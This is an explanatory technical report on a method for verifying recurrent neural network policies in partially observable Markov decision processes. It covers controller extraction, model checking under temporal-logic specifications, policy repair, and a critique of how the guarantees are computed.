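# Verifiable recurrent neural network policies for partially observable decision problems: the method of Carr, Jansen and Topcu

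## The problem: proving what an agent with incomplete information will do

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act while seeing only part of its situation. Researchers use POMDPs for robot navigation, scheduling and control. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which carry a memory from one step to the next, can learn to act well in these models. But RNNs are opaque, and it is hard to prove that an agent controlled by one will avoid danger.

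Steven Carr and Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin and Nils Jansen of Radboud University in Nijmegen proposed a way around this difficulty in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI 2020, pages 4121–4127). They extended it in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (2021, volume 72, pages 819–847). The method starts from a POMDP and a requirement, such as reaching a goal without a collision with probability at least 0.9. It trains an RNN, extracts a small machine with finite memory from it, and checks that machine against the requirement. It either produces a policy with a proof that the policy meets the requirement in the model, or stops without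 an answer after a set number of rounds.

### The agent and its memory

A POMDP builds on a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T. For every state and action, T gives the probability of each possible next state. The POMDP adds a finite set of observations Z and a function O that assigns an observation to every state. The agent receives only O(s), not the state s, and many states may share one observation. The underlying MDP is the same model with the states fully visible to the agent. The definition also covers noisy sensors, since a standard transformation moves the noise into the states.

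Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, give a small example. A robot moves on a grid of four columns and three rows and must never enter certain cells. It sees only the colour of its current cell, so it cannot tell two cells of the same colour apart. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

A policy is a rule that maps the history of observations and actions to probabilities over the next action. In general that history grows without end, so a policy of this kind may need unlimited memory. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed amount of it. In the definition that Carr and colleagues (2020) use, a controller has four parts:

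- a finite set N of memory nodes
- an initial node
- an action rule α, which maps the current node and observation to probabilities over actions
- a memory rule δ, which maps the node, the observation and the chosen action to the next node

A one-node controller has no memory and reacts only to the current observation. For the grid, Chakraborty and colleagues draw a four-node controller that moves right three times, then up until the cell is blue, then down until it is gray. The nodes let the robot count its moves. The robot reaches the safe corner with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, the chance that all three moves to the right succeed, and from there it can go back and forth between the blue and the gray cell forever.

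Once a controller makes all the choices, nothing in the POMDP remains open except chance. What is left is the induced Markov chain, whose states are pairs (s, n) of a model state and a memory node. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out its transition probabilities for controllers whose memory rule ignores the chosen action. With the action included, the formula is

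P((s, n) → (s′, n′)) = Σₐ α(a | n, O(s)) · T(s′ | s, a) · δ(n′ | n, O(s), a)

The sum runs over the actions. The first factor is the probability that the controller picks action a, the second is the probability that the model then moves to s′, and the third is 1 if the memory rule leads to n′ and 0 if it does not. The 2021 paper also allows memory rules that randomize, so there the third factor can lie between 0 and 1. A model with 1,000 states and a controller with 8 nodes give a chain of at most 8,000 pairs.

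### What a requirement looks like

Rewards are the usual way to tell a learning agent what to do, but some tasks, such as "visit A, then B, and keep doing so", are awkward to express as rewards. Carr and colleagues therefore use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for stating requirements on infinite runs. Its formulas combine basic facts about a state, such as "the agent is at the goal", with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators about time. The traffic-light examples below come from *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a monograph that Carr and Topcu co-wrote.

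| Formula | When a run satisfies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○ψ (next) | ψ holds from the second state on | ○g: the light is green one step from now |
| □ψ (always) | ψ holds at every point | □(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂): two lights are never green together |
| ◇ψ (eventually) | ψ holds at some point | ◇G: the agent reaches the goal sooner or later |
| ψ₁ U ψ₂ (until) | ψ₂ holds at some point, and ψ₁ at every point before it | ¬X U G: no contact with an obstacle before the goal |
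| □◇ψ (again and again) | ψ holds infinitely often | □◇g₁: the first light keeps turning green |

Since the model is random, a formula holds on some runs and fails on others. A specification therefore sets a bound on a probability or on an average:

- P≤0.1(◇crit) is an example from Carr and colleagues (2021). It requires that the agent reach a critical state with probability at most 10%.
- E≤5(◇exit) requires that the expected cost until the agent reaches the exit be at most 5. If every step costs 1, this means five steps on average. Later steps count as much as early ones, because there is no discounting.

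A policy satisfies a specification exactly when the Markov chain it induces does. The task in both papers is to find, for a given POMDP and specification, a finite-memory policy whose induced chain satisfies the specification.

### A worked example

The papers illustrate these definitions with a five-state POMDP. A smaller one, constructed for this report, also illustrates them and is easy to check by hand.

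The four states are x, y, a goal and a trap. The agent starts in x. States x and y both produce the observation "blue". From x, the action up leads to y and down leads to the trap. From y, down leads to the goal and up leads to the trap. The specification P≥0.9(◇goal) requires the agent to reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. An agent that could see the state would easily reach the goal by going up in x and down in y.

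Take a one-node controller first. It sees blue in both places and must treat them alike, so all it can do is choose up with some fixed probability p. Write v(s) for the probability of reaching the goal from s. Then

v(goal) = 1

v(trap) = 0

v(y) = (1 − p) · v(goal) + p · v(trap) = 1 − p

v(x) = p · v(y) + (1 − p) · v(trap) = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so the best one-node controller tosses a coin and reaches the goal with probability 1/4, far below 0.9. Randomizing does help a little, since a controller that always goes up or always goes down never reaches the goal.

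Now add a second node. In node 0 the controller goes up and switches to node 1, and in node 1 it goes down. The equations run over pairs of state and node:

v(x, 0) = v(y, 1)

v(y, 1) = v(goal) = 1

So v(x, 0) = 1, and the controller meets the specification with certainty. One bit of memory was enough.

Model checking, for a reachability requirement like this one, consists of solving such equations for the whole chain. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give the general form. The value is 1 in every target state and 0 in every state from which no path leads to the target. In all others it is the average of the successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities:

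v(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · v(s′)

The rule about zeros is needed because the trap leads only back to itself, so its averaging equation would be v(trap) = v(trap), which any number satisfies. For expected costs, the averaging equation also includes the cost of the current step, and the value in the target is 0. Formulas that involve more than reaching or avoiding something require an additional automaton to track progress, which reduces the problem to reachability again.

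### Hard to find, easy to check

A satisfying controller was easy to guess in the example, but no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy meets a probability threshold over an unlimited horizon. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable even for the basic requirement of avoiding bad states. Every method is therefore incomplete, meaning that it will sometimes miss a satisfying policy.

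A result in the same paper suggests that finite-state controllers are a reasonable place to search, at least for safety. If any policy keeps the agent out of the bad states forever with probability above a given threshold, then some finite-state controller does too. In principle, one could list all deterministic controllers by size and check each in turn. The search would end if a solution exists and run forever if none does, and because the problem is undecidable, no general method can tell the two cases apart.

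Restricted versions of the problem can be solved by algorithms but remain hard. Carr, Jansen and colleagues collected the known results in the 2019 paper that preceded the method. Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, and maximizing the reward with limited memory and a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. For LTL formulas and limited memory, they cite a result that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst cases take exponential time. Carr and colleagues (2021) repeat this last result and elsewhere call their problem undecidable. The two claims are consistent because the EXPTIME result comes from a study of qualitative requirements, where the formula has to hold with probability 1, while a threshold such as 0.9 makes the problem different and harder.

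Checking a given controller takes far less computation than finding one. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the POMDP and the controller, not counting the effect of the formula's length. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do this routinely, and Carr and colleagues (2019) say such tools can handle Markov chains with billions of states. The approach depends on this difference. If another procedure can supply good candidates, even without guarantees of its own, a model checker can determine which of them are acceptable.

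### Why not verify the network itself?

RNNs are an obvious source of candidates. Like a controller, an RNN policy has a memory rule and an action rule, but its memory is a vector of real numbers, called the hidden state, instead of a node. Training adjusts both rules together from sequences of data, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to remember.

The hidden state also makes a proof difficult. It can take infinitely many values, so pairing it with the model states does not generally give a finite chain to solve. Hudák and colleagues state that the value of an RNN policy cannot be found analytically and that in practice people estimate it by simulation. Such an estimate may be quite good, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, which safety requirements often concern.

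Other researchers had tried to verify networks directly by translating them into constraints for a solver. For an RNN, this means fixing a sequence length and unrolling the network into an ordinary feedforward one with a layer for every step. Carr and colleagues (2021) object that the computation these methods require grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the network. They also object that the tools of the time relied on rectified linear units, which output the larger of zero and their input, so they could not handle the long short-term memory (LSTM) networks that Carr and colleagues train, whose units are built to retain information over many steps. Unrolling also limits a proof to the chosen sequence length, so a proof about runs of 20 steps does not cover step 21.

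In a separate line of work, researchers had extracted finite automata from trained networks since the early 1990s, but according to Carr and colleagues (2020), this work did not connect the automata to formal verification. Tools such as PRISM-POMDP could compute POMDP policies with guarantees and without a network, but only for small models. The field lacked a loop in which a network generates a policy, a model checker tests it, and the results of a failed test are used to improve the next policy.

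### The 2019 predecessor and what came after it

Most of that loop was in place a year before the first of the two papers. Carr, Jansen and colleagues, a group of six that included Topcu, described it in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), at IJCAI 2019 (pages 5532–5539). The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute a policy that satisfies the specification in the underlying MDP, where the agent sees everything.
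2. Follow that policy to generate runs, replace the states in them by observations, and train an LSTM network on the result.
3. Read off from the network a probability for each action under each observation. This gives a policy without memory.
4. Build the induced Markov chain and check it.
5. If the check fails, locate the states where the specification is in danger, adjust the action probabilities there with a small optimization problem, generate new runs from those states and retrain.

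The weak point is step 3. A policy without memory cannot solve even the small worked example above. When a problem required memory, the researchers wrote the memory rule themselves, using what they knew about the problem. Their example rule moves to the next memory node whenever an observation repeats. They then combined the POMDP with these nodes into a larger model, so the network only had to learn which action to take for each pair of observation and node.

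In the worked example this rule would succeed, provided the node changes before the agent acts on the second "blue", but someone has to think of the rule. The controller's nodes must also record which observations have already occurred, or it can't detect a repetition. The number of nodes was also chosen by hand. It was one more than the maze's size parameter for the maze benchmarks, one less than the side length for the open grids, and the number of rocks for a benchmark about a rover that examines rocks. An RNN trained on whole sequences develops some memory of its own, but the 2019 method did not use the structure of that memory.

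Carr and colleagues (2020) replaced the handwritten rule with automatic extraction. They insert a small network, called a quantized bottleneck, that turns the hidden state into one of finitely many codes, which become the controller's nodes. When a check fails, the method must choose between a larger controller and more training, a choice the 2019 loop did not have. The controller may be too coarse to reproduce what the network has learned, or the network may not have learned enough, so the paper adds a test to decide between the two remedies.

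Carr and colleagues (2021) say their paper builds on both earlier ones. Its main novelty is the "task-aware" version, which generates training data from a product model that combines the POMDP with an automaton tracking progress on the LTL formula. They also study how the number of nodes in the controller affects the result. A larger controller tends to satisfy the specification with higher probability, up to a point, and takes longer to verify.

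## Training the network, extracting a controller and repairing it

To start the loop, Carr and colleagues (2021) generate training data by planning for an agent that sees the state, which is much easier than planning for one that sees only part of it. They then train the network to imitate that agent.

### Training data from an agent that sees the state

As in the 2019 method, the runs come from a policy that satisfies the specification in the underlying MDP, and observations then replace the states. The model checker Storm computes this policy. Each run starts in a random initial state and continues until it reaches a maximum length or a dead end. In the worked example above, where states x and y look alike, this gives the sequence "blue, up, blue, down, goal".

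Carr and colleagues call this approach QMDP, after a standard approximation. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s if the agent sees the state at every step. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors, can compute these numbers for models with millions of states. An agent that doesn't see the state can still compute a belief b, which is a probability for each state given the history. QMDP scores an action by averaging over the belief:

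Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

The implementation Carr and colleagues describe is simpler than this formula because the agent that produces the runs acts on the state itself. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Carr, Jansen and Topcu co-wrote, uses the formula directly. Its demonstrating agent tracks the belief and acts on it, and the network learns from the agent's action probabilities.

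Neither version accounts for the value of gathering information. Suppose the agent in the worked example starts in x or y with equal probability and can look to find out where it is, for a small penalty. If it looks first, it can always reach the goal, but without looking, no policy succeeds with probability above 1/2. An agent that already sees the state has no reason to look, so the data give the network no examples of looking. The belief average assumes that the state becomes known after one step whatever the agent does, so it gives looking and waiting the same score if they carry the same penalty.

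Carr and colleagues acknowledge that QMDP is suboptimal but say they chose it because it is simple and provides good initial guesses. Because QMDP does not value gathering information, the action that checks a rock never appeared in their training data for RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover examines rocks. Galesloot and colleagues suspect that the same weakness caused their poorest result, on a grid game that requires information gathering. Hudák and colleagues object more generally that model-based training of this kind relies on suboptimal approximations and does not scale.

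### Fitting the network

The network has three layers. The input layer receives the observation as a vector with a single 1 that marks which observation it is, an LSTM layer maintains the hidden state, and a softmax layer outputs a probability for each action. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded action. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the action frequencies in the data.

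Carr and colleagues illustrate this with three sequences from their five-state example. All three begin with "blue", and the next action is up in two of them and down in the third, so the trained network goes up with probability 0.67. After "blue, up, blue" the only recorded action is down, and the network chooses it with probability 1. They give the loss for the first choice as about 0.585, which is the loss in bits on a sequence whose first action is up. The average over all three sequences is 0.918 bits.

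The amount of data grows with the size of the problem. For grids with a moving obstacle, Carr and colleagues used about 1,500 samples at side length 4 and about a million at side lengths 20 and 30. The trained networks agreed with 84% to 90% of the recorded actions. Perfect agreement is often impossible because the demonstrating agent may act differently after two histories that the network cannot distinguish.

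Finding the MDP policy for the largest grids takes a lot of computation, so Carr and colleagues took the sequences for those grids from a grid of side length 10 with the same observations and actions. The network can learn from these sequences because it never receives the state, and its input has the same form on every grid.

### From hidden state to memory nodes

The trained network still has a real-valued memory. Carr and colleagues turn this memory into a finite set of nodes by adapting quantized bottleneck insertion. Koul, Fern and Greydanus introduced this technique in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) to find out what game-playing networks store in their memory, not to prove properties of a policy.

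The bottleneck is an autoencoder, a pair of small networks trained to reproduce their input. The encoder E compresses the hidden state h into B numbers between −1 and 1. Rounding turns each number into −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder D reconstructs a hidden state from the resulting code:

b(h) = D(round(E(h)))

Koul and colleagues run the trained policy, collect the hidden states it passes through, and train E and D to bring b(h) close to h. Rounding has slope zero almost everywhere, which would block gradient-based training, so they compute gradients as if there were no rounding. They also replace the usual activation function, tanh(x), with 1.5·tanh(x) + 0.5·tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero, because the steepness of tanh(x) there makes the middle value hard to learn.

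A bottleneck with B units has 3ᴮ possible codes, which is 3 for one unit, 27 for three and 6,561 for eight. The controller usually has fewer nodes than that, because many codes never occur. The 2021 paper confusingly uses the symbol B_h for two quantities. It is the number of units in the description of the bottleneck, but the number of memory nodes in much of the procedure and the experiments, where the default maximum is 8. A limit of eight nodes is much stricter than a limit of eight units. Below, B always means the number of units.

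The position of the bottleneck also matters. Koul and colleagues put it in the path from the recurrent layer's output back to its input, so the network carries only the code forward. Carr and colleagues describe a bottleneck directly before the softmax layer. They also note that the same code, action and observation may lead to different next codes. This suggests that the recurrent layer still passes on its real-valued state. If so, the code only summarizes the memory, and the extracted controller may act differently from the network. A memory rule that randomizes between the possible next codes could account for this variation, but Carr and colleagues judged that it would not justify the extra sampling.

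### Filling the transition table

With the bottleneck in place, the method simulates the network on the POMDP. At each step it records the current code, the action, the observation that follows and the next code. Each code that occurs becomes a memory node. The memory rule is a table with a row for each node, a column for each pair of action and observation, and the next node in each cell. For the action rule, the method records the softmax layer's action probabilities for every pair of node and observation.

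The grid benchmarks with temporal logic requirements have 256 observations and 4 actions, so the table has 1,024 columns, or 8,192 cells for a controller with 8 nodes. Simulation fills only the cells it visits. But a softmax layer gives every action a positive probability, so the induced Markov chain may well reach combinations that the simulation missed, and the model checker needs a next node for those too. Carr and colleagues do not explain how they fill these cells. Galesloot and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the table from the network. They decode each node into a hidden state, run the recurrent layer once for every observation, and delete the nodes that the controller cannot reach.

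### How faithful are the extracted machines?

Koul and colleagues first tested their technique on three synthetic tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. After a standard minimization step, they recovered that machine in 11 of 12 configurations. In the Atari game Pong, a machine with three memory states achieved the maximum score of 21, the same as the network. Even after they trained the network further with the bottleneck in place, the extracted machines scored at most 423 in Breakout, compared with 773 for the original network, and at most 1,430 in Space Invaders, compared with 1,820.

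Koul and colleagues traced these losses to rare situations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the extracted policy did not press the fire button after clearing the first board, as the game requires. Such errors are worrying for safety because dangerous situations are often rare. The model checker is an advantage here because it computes the effect of such an error on the whole POMDP, while Koul and colleagues could only compare scores.

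Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, examined machines of this kind more closely and found that minimization merges situations that differ in meaning. They therefore worked with the larger, unminimized machines. In seven deterministic Atari games, they could remove every observation-dependent branch without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions.

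The results were different in random environments. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, 184 of 195 branching points survived in one configuration and 230 of 249 in another. In stochastic versions of the Atari games, different episodes led mostly to separate sets of memory states. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their extraction was inadequate or the networks had really stored many separate action patterns.

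POMDPs are usually also random, so a table built from simulations may keep growing with more simulation. A narrow bottleneck limits this growth, and Carr and colleagues use bottlenecks far narrower than the 32 or 64 units Danesh and colleagues used for Atari. But a narrow bottleneck may merge histories that the network had learned to distinguish.

Other ways to group hidden states may work better. Galesloot and colleagues compared a bottleneck trained after the network, one trained together with it, and k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means++ gave the best results overall. Training the bottleneck with the network sometimes helped but was less stable. Galesloot and colleagues describe the best way to extract a finite machine from an RNN as an open problem.

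### Too little memory or too little training?

The method builds the Markov chain induced by the controller and checks it against the specification. If the check fails, the method identifies the critical states, which are the pairs of model state and memory node whose value is on the wrong side of a cut-off. Model checking has already computed these values. Carr and colleagues (2019) let the cut-off depend on the state and on the bound in the specification, but they give no formula for it. They note that some states may remain critical even after the controller satisfies the specification.

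In the worked example, the one-node controller that tosses a coin has value 1/4 in x and 1/2 in y. Both x and y are critical if the cut-off is the specification's bound of 0.9.

The method then measures how decisive the controller is in the critical states. For a distribution μ over the action set A, the normalized entropy is

H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) · log μ(a), with the logarithm taken to base |A|

It is 0 when the controller always takes the same action and 1 when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.47. The method averages H over all critical states and compares the result with a threshold η, which is 0.5 in the papers' example:

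- If the average is above η, the method generates more data and retrains the network.
- If the average is at or below η, the method allows more memory and extracts a new controller. Once memory has reached its maximum, it retrains instead.

A nearly uniform choice among actions suggests that the network is responding to inputs it was not trained on. If the controller strongly favors one action and still fails, it is more likely to be too coarse a copy of the network.

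Carr and colleagues (2020) state this rule in their introduction and their section on policy improvement, but their outline reverses it, adding memory when entropy is high. The outline is almost certainly wrong, because the 2021 paper and the monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues both give the version in the list above. The section on policy improvement prescribes retraining for an average "> η" and more memory for "≥ η", but the second sign should be ≤.

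Entropy may not be able to separate the two causes. A network that has learned the worked example perfectly goes up with near certainty after the first "blue" and down with near certainty after the second. If the bottleneck gives both hidden states the same code, a decoder trained to minimize squared error returns a point halfway between them. If the network was equally sure of both actions, the softmax layer then gives each a probability of 1/2. The entropy is 1, so the method retrains the network, although only the controller lacks memory.

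The opposite error is also possible. A network trained on data without a "look" action may give a poor choice a high probability. Its entropy is then low, so the method adds memory, which can't supply an action that the network never learned. In the three-sequence example, the network gives its two options probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, for an entropy of 0.918. This reflects a real ambiguity in the data that more sequences with the same frequencies would not remove.

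Measurements reported by Carr and colleagues (2021) support the first concern. After training on many samples, controllers with more memory had lower entropy than those with less, probably because they copied the network better. High entropy can therefore be a sign of too little memory. Comparing the controller's action probabilities with the network's after the same histories would be more informative. If the network strongly favours one action and the controller does not, the fault lies in the extraction.

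The model checker tests every new controller, so a wrong diagnosis cannot produce a false guarantee. But it can waste rounds, and the method may run out of them before it tries the right remedy.

### Repairing the policy where it fails

When the method decides to retrain, it first adjusts the policy that generates the data. For an observation z, it looks for action probabilities π(a | z) that make the worst state behind that observation as good as possible:

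maximize over π(· | z) the smallest pₛ among the states s with O(s) = z,

where pₛ = Σₐ π(a | z) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · p*(s′)

Here p*(s′) is the old controller's probability of success from s′, as found by model checking. These values are constants, so pₛ depends linearly on the action probabilities and a linear-programming solver can find the optimum quickly. The formula as printed suits a lower bound on the probability of success. Carr and colleagues (2019) introduce it with an upper bound on the probability of satisfying a specification, for which p* would have to be the probability of violating it.

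The worked example shows what this calculation achieves. Start from the one-node controller with p = 1/2, where p is the probability of going up. The old values are p*(y) = 1/2, p*(goal) = 1 and p*(trap) = 0, so

pₓ = p · 1/2 + (1 − p) · 0 = p/2

p_y = p · 0 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p

The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 1/3. It was 1/4 before, so the policy has improved by this measure. But its true probability of reaching the goal from x has fallen from 0.25 to p(1 − p) = 2/9, or about 0.22.

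The estimate is wrong because it changes the policy for only one step and assumes that an agent arriving in y will still go down with probability 1/2, as the old controller did. A one-node controller has to use the same p in both states, so going up more often in x also means going up more often in y. Repeating the calculation gives p = 3/4 and then p = 4/5, which lowers the success probability to 3/16 and then 4/25. With further repetitions, the success probability tends to zero.

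In 2019, Carr and colleagues described the improvement from the linear program as local, "without any guarantees on the global behavior", and in 2021 they expected it only to produce better training data. Any guarantee has to come from the next round of model checking.

As in the 2019 paper, the new runs follow the adjusted policy and start from the critical states, so the network trains more on situations where the last controller failed.

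This step can add data that contradict the old data. Runs that start in x and y both begin with "blue", but the right action is up in x and down in y. The contradiction arises if the network starts both runs with an empty memory. Each critical state comes with a memory node, and starting the network from a hidden state that matches this node could separate the two cases. Carr and colleagues draw the start of each run from these pairs of state and node, but the sequences they describe contain only observations and actions.

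After retraining, the method extracts a new controller and checks it. The loop ends when a controller satisfies the specification or after a fixed maximum number of retraining rounds. The 2019 version also stops when the improvement between rounds falls below a threshold set by the user. In their experiments, Carr and colleagues (2021) set no required probability and always ran ten rounds, to see how good a controller the method could find.

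## The task-aware version and what the guarantee covers

In some tasks, the right action depends on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that must visit two goals repeatedly may have to turn left or right in the same cell, depending on which goal comes next. In the version described so far, the network has to learn this from the training runs alone. In 2021, Carr and colleagues added a "task-aware" version, which generates the runs from a model that records progress on the task.

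### An automaton that tracks progress

Standard algorithms translate any LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the states an agent passes through, such as "goal" or "obstacle", and moves to exactly one next state each time. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (Inf, Fin) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in Inf infinitely often and every state in Fin only finitely often.

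In the Slippery benchmark, an agent on a grid sometimes slips sideways. It must visit G₁ and G₂ again and again and never touch an obstacle X, which is the formula □◇G₁ ∧ □◇G₂ ∧ ¬◇X. Four automaton states are enough for it:

| Automaton state | Next state at G₁ | At G₂ | At X | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ due | G₂ due | G₁ due | failed | G₁ due |
| G₂ due | G₂ due | round complete | failed | G₂ due |
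| round complete | G₂ due | G₁ due | failed | G₁ due |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

One pair is enough, with Inf = {round complete} and Fin = {failed}. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the number of labels, but translation tools usually produce much smaller automata.

For the next step, Carr and colleagues rely on Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. (The two papers call the sets in each pair L and K but give the letters opposite roles, which matters to anyone implementing the method.) The product model combines the POMDP with the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state, and its transition probabilities are

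T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on the labels of s, and 0 otherwise.

A 25-cell grid and the automaton above give at most 100 pairs. Bouton and colleagues leave the observations unchanged, so the agent has to infer q, just as it infers s.

### What the product adds to the data

For example, a corridor could have three cells, with G₁ at the left end, m in the middle and G₂ at the right end. If the agent that generates the training runs chooses its action from the current cell alone and always goes right in m, it never returns to G₁. If it tosses a coin to choose a direction in m, it visits both goals infinitely often, but a network trained on these runs would learn only to do the same. On a grid with obstacles, this random movement also increases the risk of a collision.

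In the product model, the agent can go left in (m, G₁ due) and right in (m, G₂ due). The runs then alternate between the goals, and the network can learn that the correct action in m depends on which goal the agent visited last.

The counterexamples also change, becoming triples (n, s, q) of memory node, model state and automaton state. If a controller passes through m in the same memory node whether G₁ or G₂ is due, its memory lacks the information it needs to choose the right goal. When the method generates new runs from such a triple, the demonstrating agent knows which goal to go to. But the network still receives only observations, so the new runs can contradict each other, as in the basic version.

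Carr and colleagues attribute the better results of the task-aware version to its more detailed counterexamples. For the corridor task, any benefit must come from the runs, because the satisfaction probabilities add no detail. The controller does not see q, and the formula concerns only the long run, so the probability of success from (n, s) is the same whichever goal is due. The probabilities or costs differ for tasks with a definite order, such as delivering an object from G₁ to G₂, where fewer steps remain after the pickup than before it.

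For a formula with a single "until" or "eventually", the product adds nothing. The automaton for ¬X U G has one "undecided" state and two final states, for success and failure. While the outcome is undecided, q is always "undecided", so (s, q) contains no more information than s. Both papers note that such a formula is already a reachability problem.

### Reaching an end component is not enough

Carr and colleagues evaluate a controller on the product model by computing the probability of reaching certain maximal end components. They write that this gives "the same guarantees" as checking the formula on the induced Markov chain, and refer to Bouton and colleagues for the full definition of the target.

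An end component of an MDP is a set of states with a selection of permitted actions in each. The permitted actions never lead out of the set, and they can lead from any state in it to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Bouton and colleagues compute the maximal end components of the underlying MDP of the product. They call a state a success state if its component contains a state that the formula requires to be visited infinitely often and no state that may be visited only finitely often. They then look for a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a success state.

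This works if the agent sees the state. A theorem by de Alfaro, which *Revelations* (2024) restates, guarantees that from any state of an end component, some strategy will, with probability 1, stay inside the component forever and visit each of its states infinitely often. That strategy may need to know the current state, yet Bouton and colleagues describe the construction as "agnostic to partial observability" and conclude that the formula holds with probability 1 from every success state.

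A small example, which is not from any of the papers, shows what can go wrong. States u and v produce the same observation. Action a leads from u to v, and action b leads from v to u. Every other choice leads to a trap. The agent starts in u, and the task □◇u requires it to visit u infinitely often.

The states u and v, with a permitted in u and b in v, form an end component that contains u, so both are success states. The agent starts in one of them, so every controller reaches a success state with probability 1. But the one-node controller that always plays a takes the agent from u to v and then into the trap, so it satisfies the task with probability 0.

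A good controller exists here, because two nodes are enough to alternate between a and b. The error is in the evaluation, which gives the good controller and the bad one the same value. If the agent instead starts in u or v with equal probability, the reduction also gets the best achievable value wrong. Any first action leads to the trap with probability 1/2, so no policy satisfies the task with probability above 1/2, but the reduction still gives 1. This contradicts the theorem Bouton and colleagues state.

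A safe check uses the bottom components of the Markov chain that the controller induces on the product. A bottom component is a set of states that the chain can't leave and in which every state can reach every other. With probability 1, a finite chain enters a bottom component and then visits all of that component's states infinitely often. The probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the probability of entering a bottom component that meets the Rabin condition. For the controller that always plays a, the only bottom component is the trap, so this probability is 0. For the alternating controller, the only bottom component is {(u, 0), (v, 1)}, which contains u, so the probability is 1. An ordinary LTL check on a Markov chain does this calculation.

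Carr and colleagues' check is correct if they computed the maximal end components after fixing the controller. Fixing the controller induces a Markov chain, in which there is no choice of action, so the chain's maximal end components are its bottom components. But Carr and colleagues describe the target as the end components of the product model, and Bouton and colleagues compute these before choosing a policy.

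The problem arises for tasks that never finish, including "always avoid X", because an agent in a state where it could avoid X may still run into it. It does not arise when reaching a target completes the task. Among the benchmarks with temporal logic tasks, only Slippery has a task that never finishes, so only the task-aware results for Slippery are in doubt. The papers do not show how the software computed these results, so readers cannot tell whether the problem affected any reported number. Repeating the ordinary LTL check on the extracted controllers would show whether it did.

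The way the method generates training data has a similar gap. In the task-aware version, the demonstrating agent maximizes the probability of reaching the end components. This criterion does not determine what the agent does inside an end component, where it spends most of the run if the task is recurring.

### What other researchers found

Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, call the flaw in the reduction the "common policy issue". Each state of an end component may have a winning action, but an agent that cannot tell the states apart needs one policy that works for all of them.

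Zhou and colleagues tested the method of Bouton and colleagues on a small POMDP in which the agent must avoid two states and visit either of two others infinitely often. The method reported a satisfaction probability of 1, but the resulting policy satisfied the task with probability 0. The solver had stopped planning once it reached a state it classed as successful, so the policy lacked the action needed to continue. Zhou and colleagues found a policy with a guaranteed probability of at least 0.8.

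Bouton and colleagues report simulation tests of their results only for a task of reaching two places while avoiding a third. That task ends once the agent has visited both places, so the tests could not have revealed the problem.

Zhou and colleagues replace end components with "winning supports", sets of states for which a single policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the set, even though the agent knows only which states are possible. The reward for a belief is the largest probability it assigns to any one winning support, which gives a lower bound on the true probability of success. The number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states, so they search only some of them.

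Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, reach a related conclusion for models in which every state the agent enters may be revealed to it. In these models, the highest probability of satisfying an LTL task equals the highest probability that the agent knowingly reaches a state from which some policy succeeds with probability 1. The end-component reduction leaves out the requirement that the agent know it has reached such a state.

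Zhou and colleagues mention Carr and colleagues only as an example of finite-memory work and do not examine their check. They argue that finite-memory methods do not capture the gradual loss of probability when an agent cannot tell states apart. This is a fair concern about searching for a controller, but it does not apply to checking one, because the induced chain is finite and its bottom components account for every such loss.

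### What the guarantee says

The method is sound in the sense that, if the check is correct and the method reports success, the Markov chain that the extracted controller induces in the given POMDP satisfies the specification.

The guarantee covers the extracted controller, not the RNN. Carr and colleagues write that the guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. In the example with u and v, a network might alternate correctly for a thousand steps while its real-valued memory slowly drifts, and then play action a twice in a row. The two-node controller extracted from it would alternate forever, but the proof for that controller would not rule out the network's drift. The title phrase "verifiable RNN-based policies" is therefore easy to misread, since an engineer who wants the guarantee must deploy the controller rather than the network.

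The deployed controller must also be exactly the one that the model checker tested, including its random choices. In the first worked example, the coin-tossing controller would never reach the goal if it always took the most likely action instead of choosing randomly.

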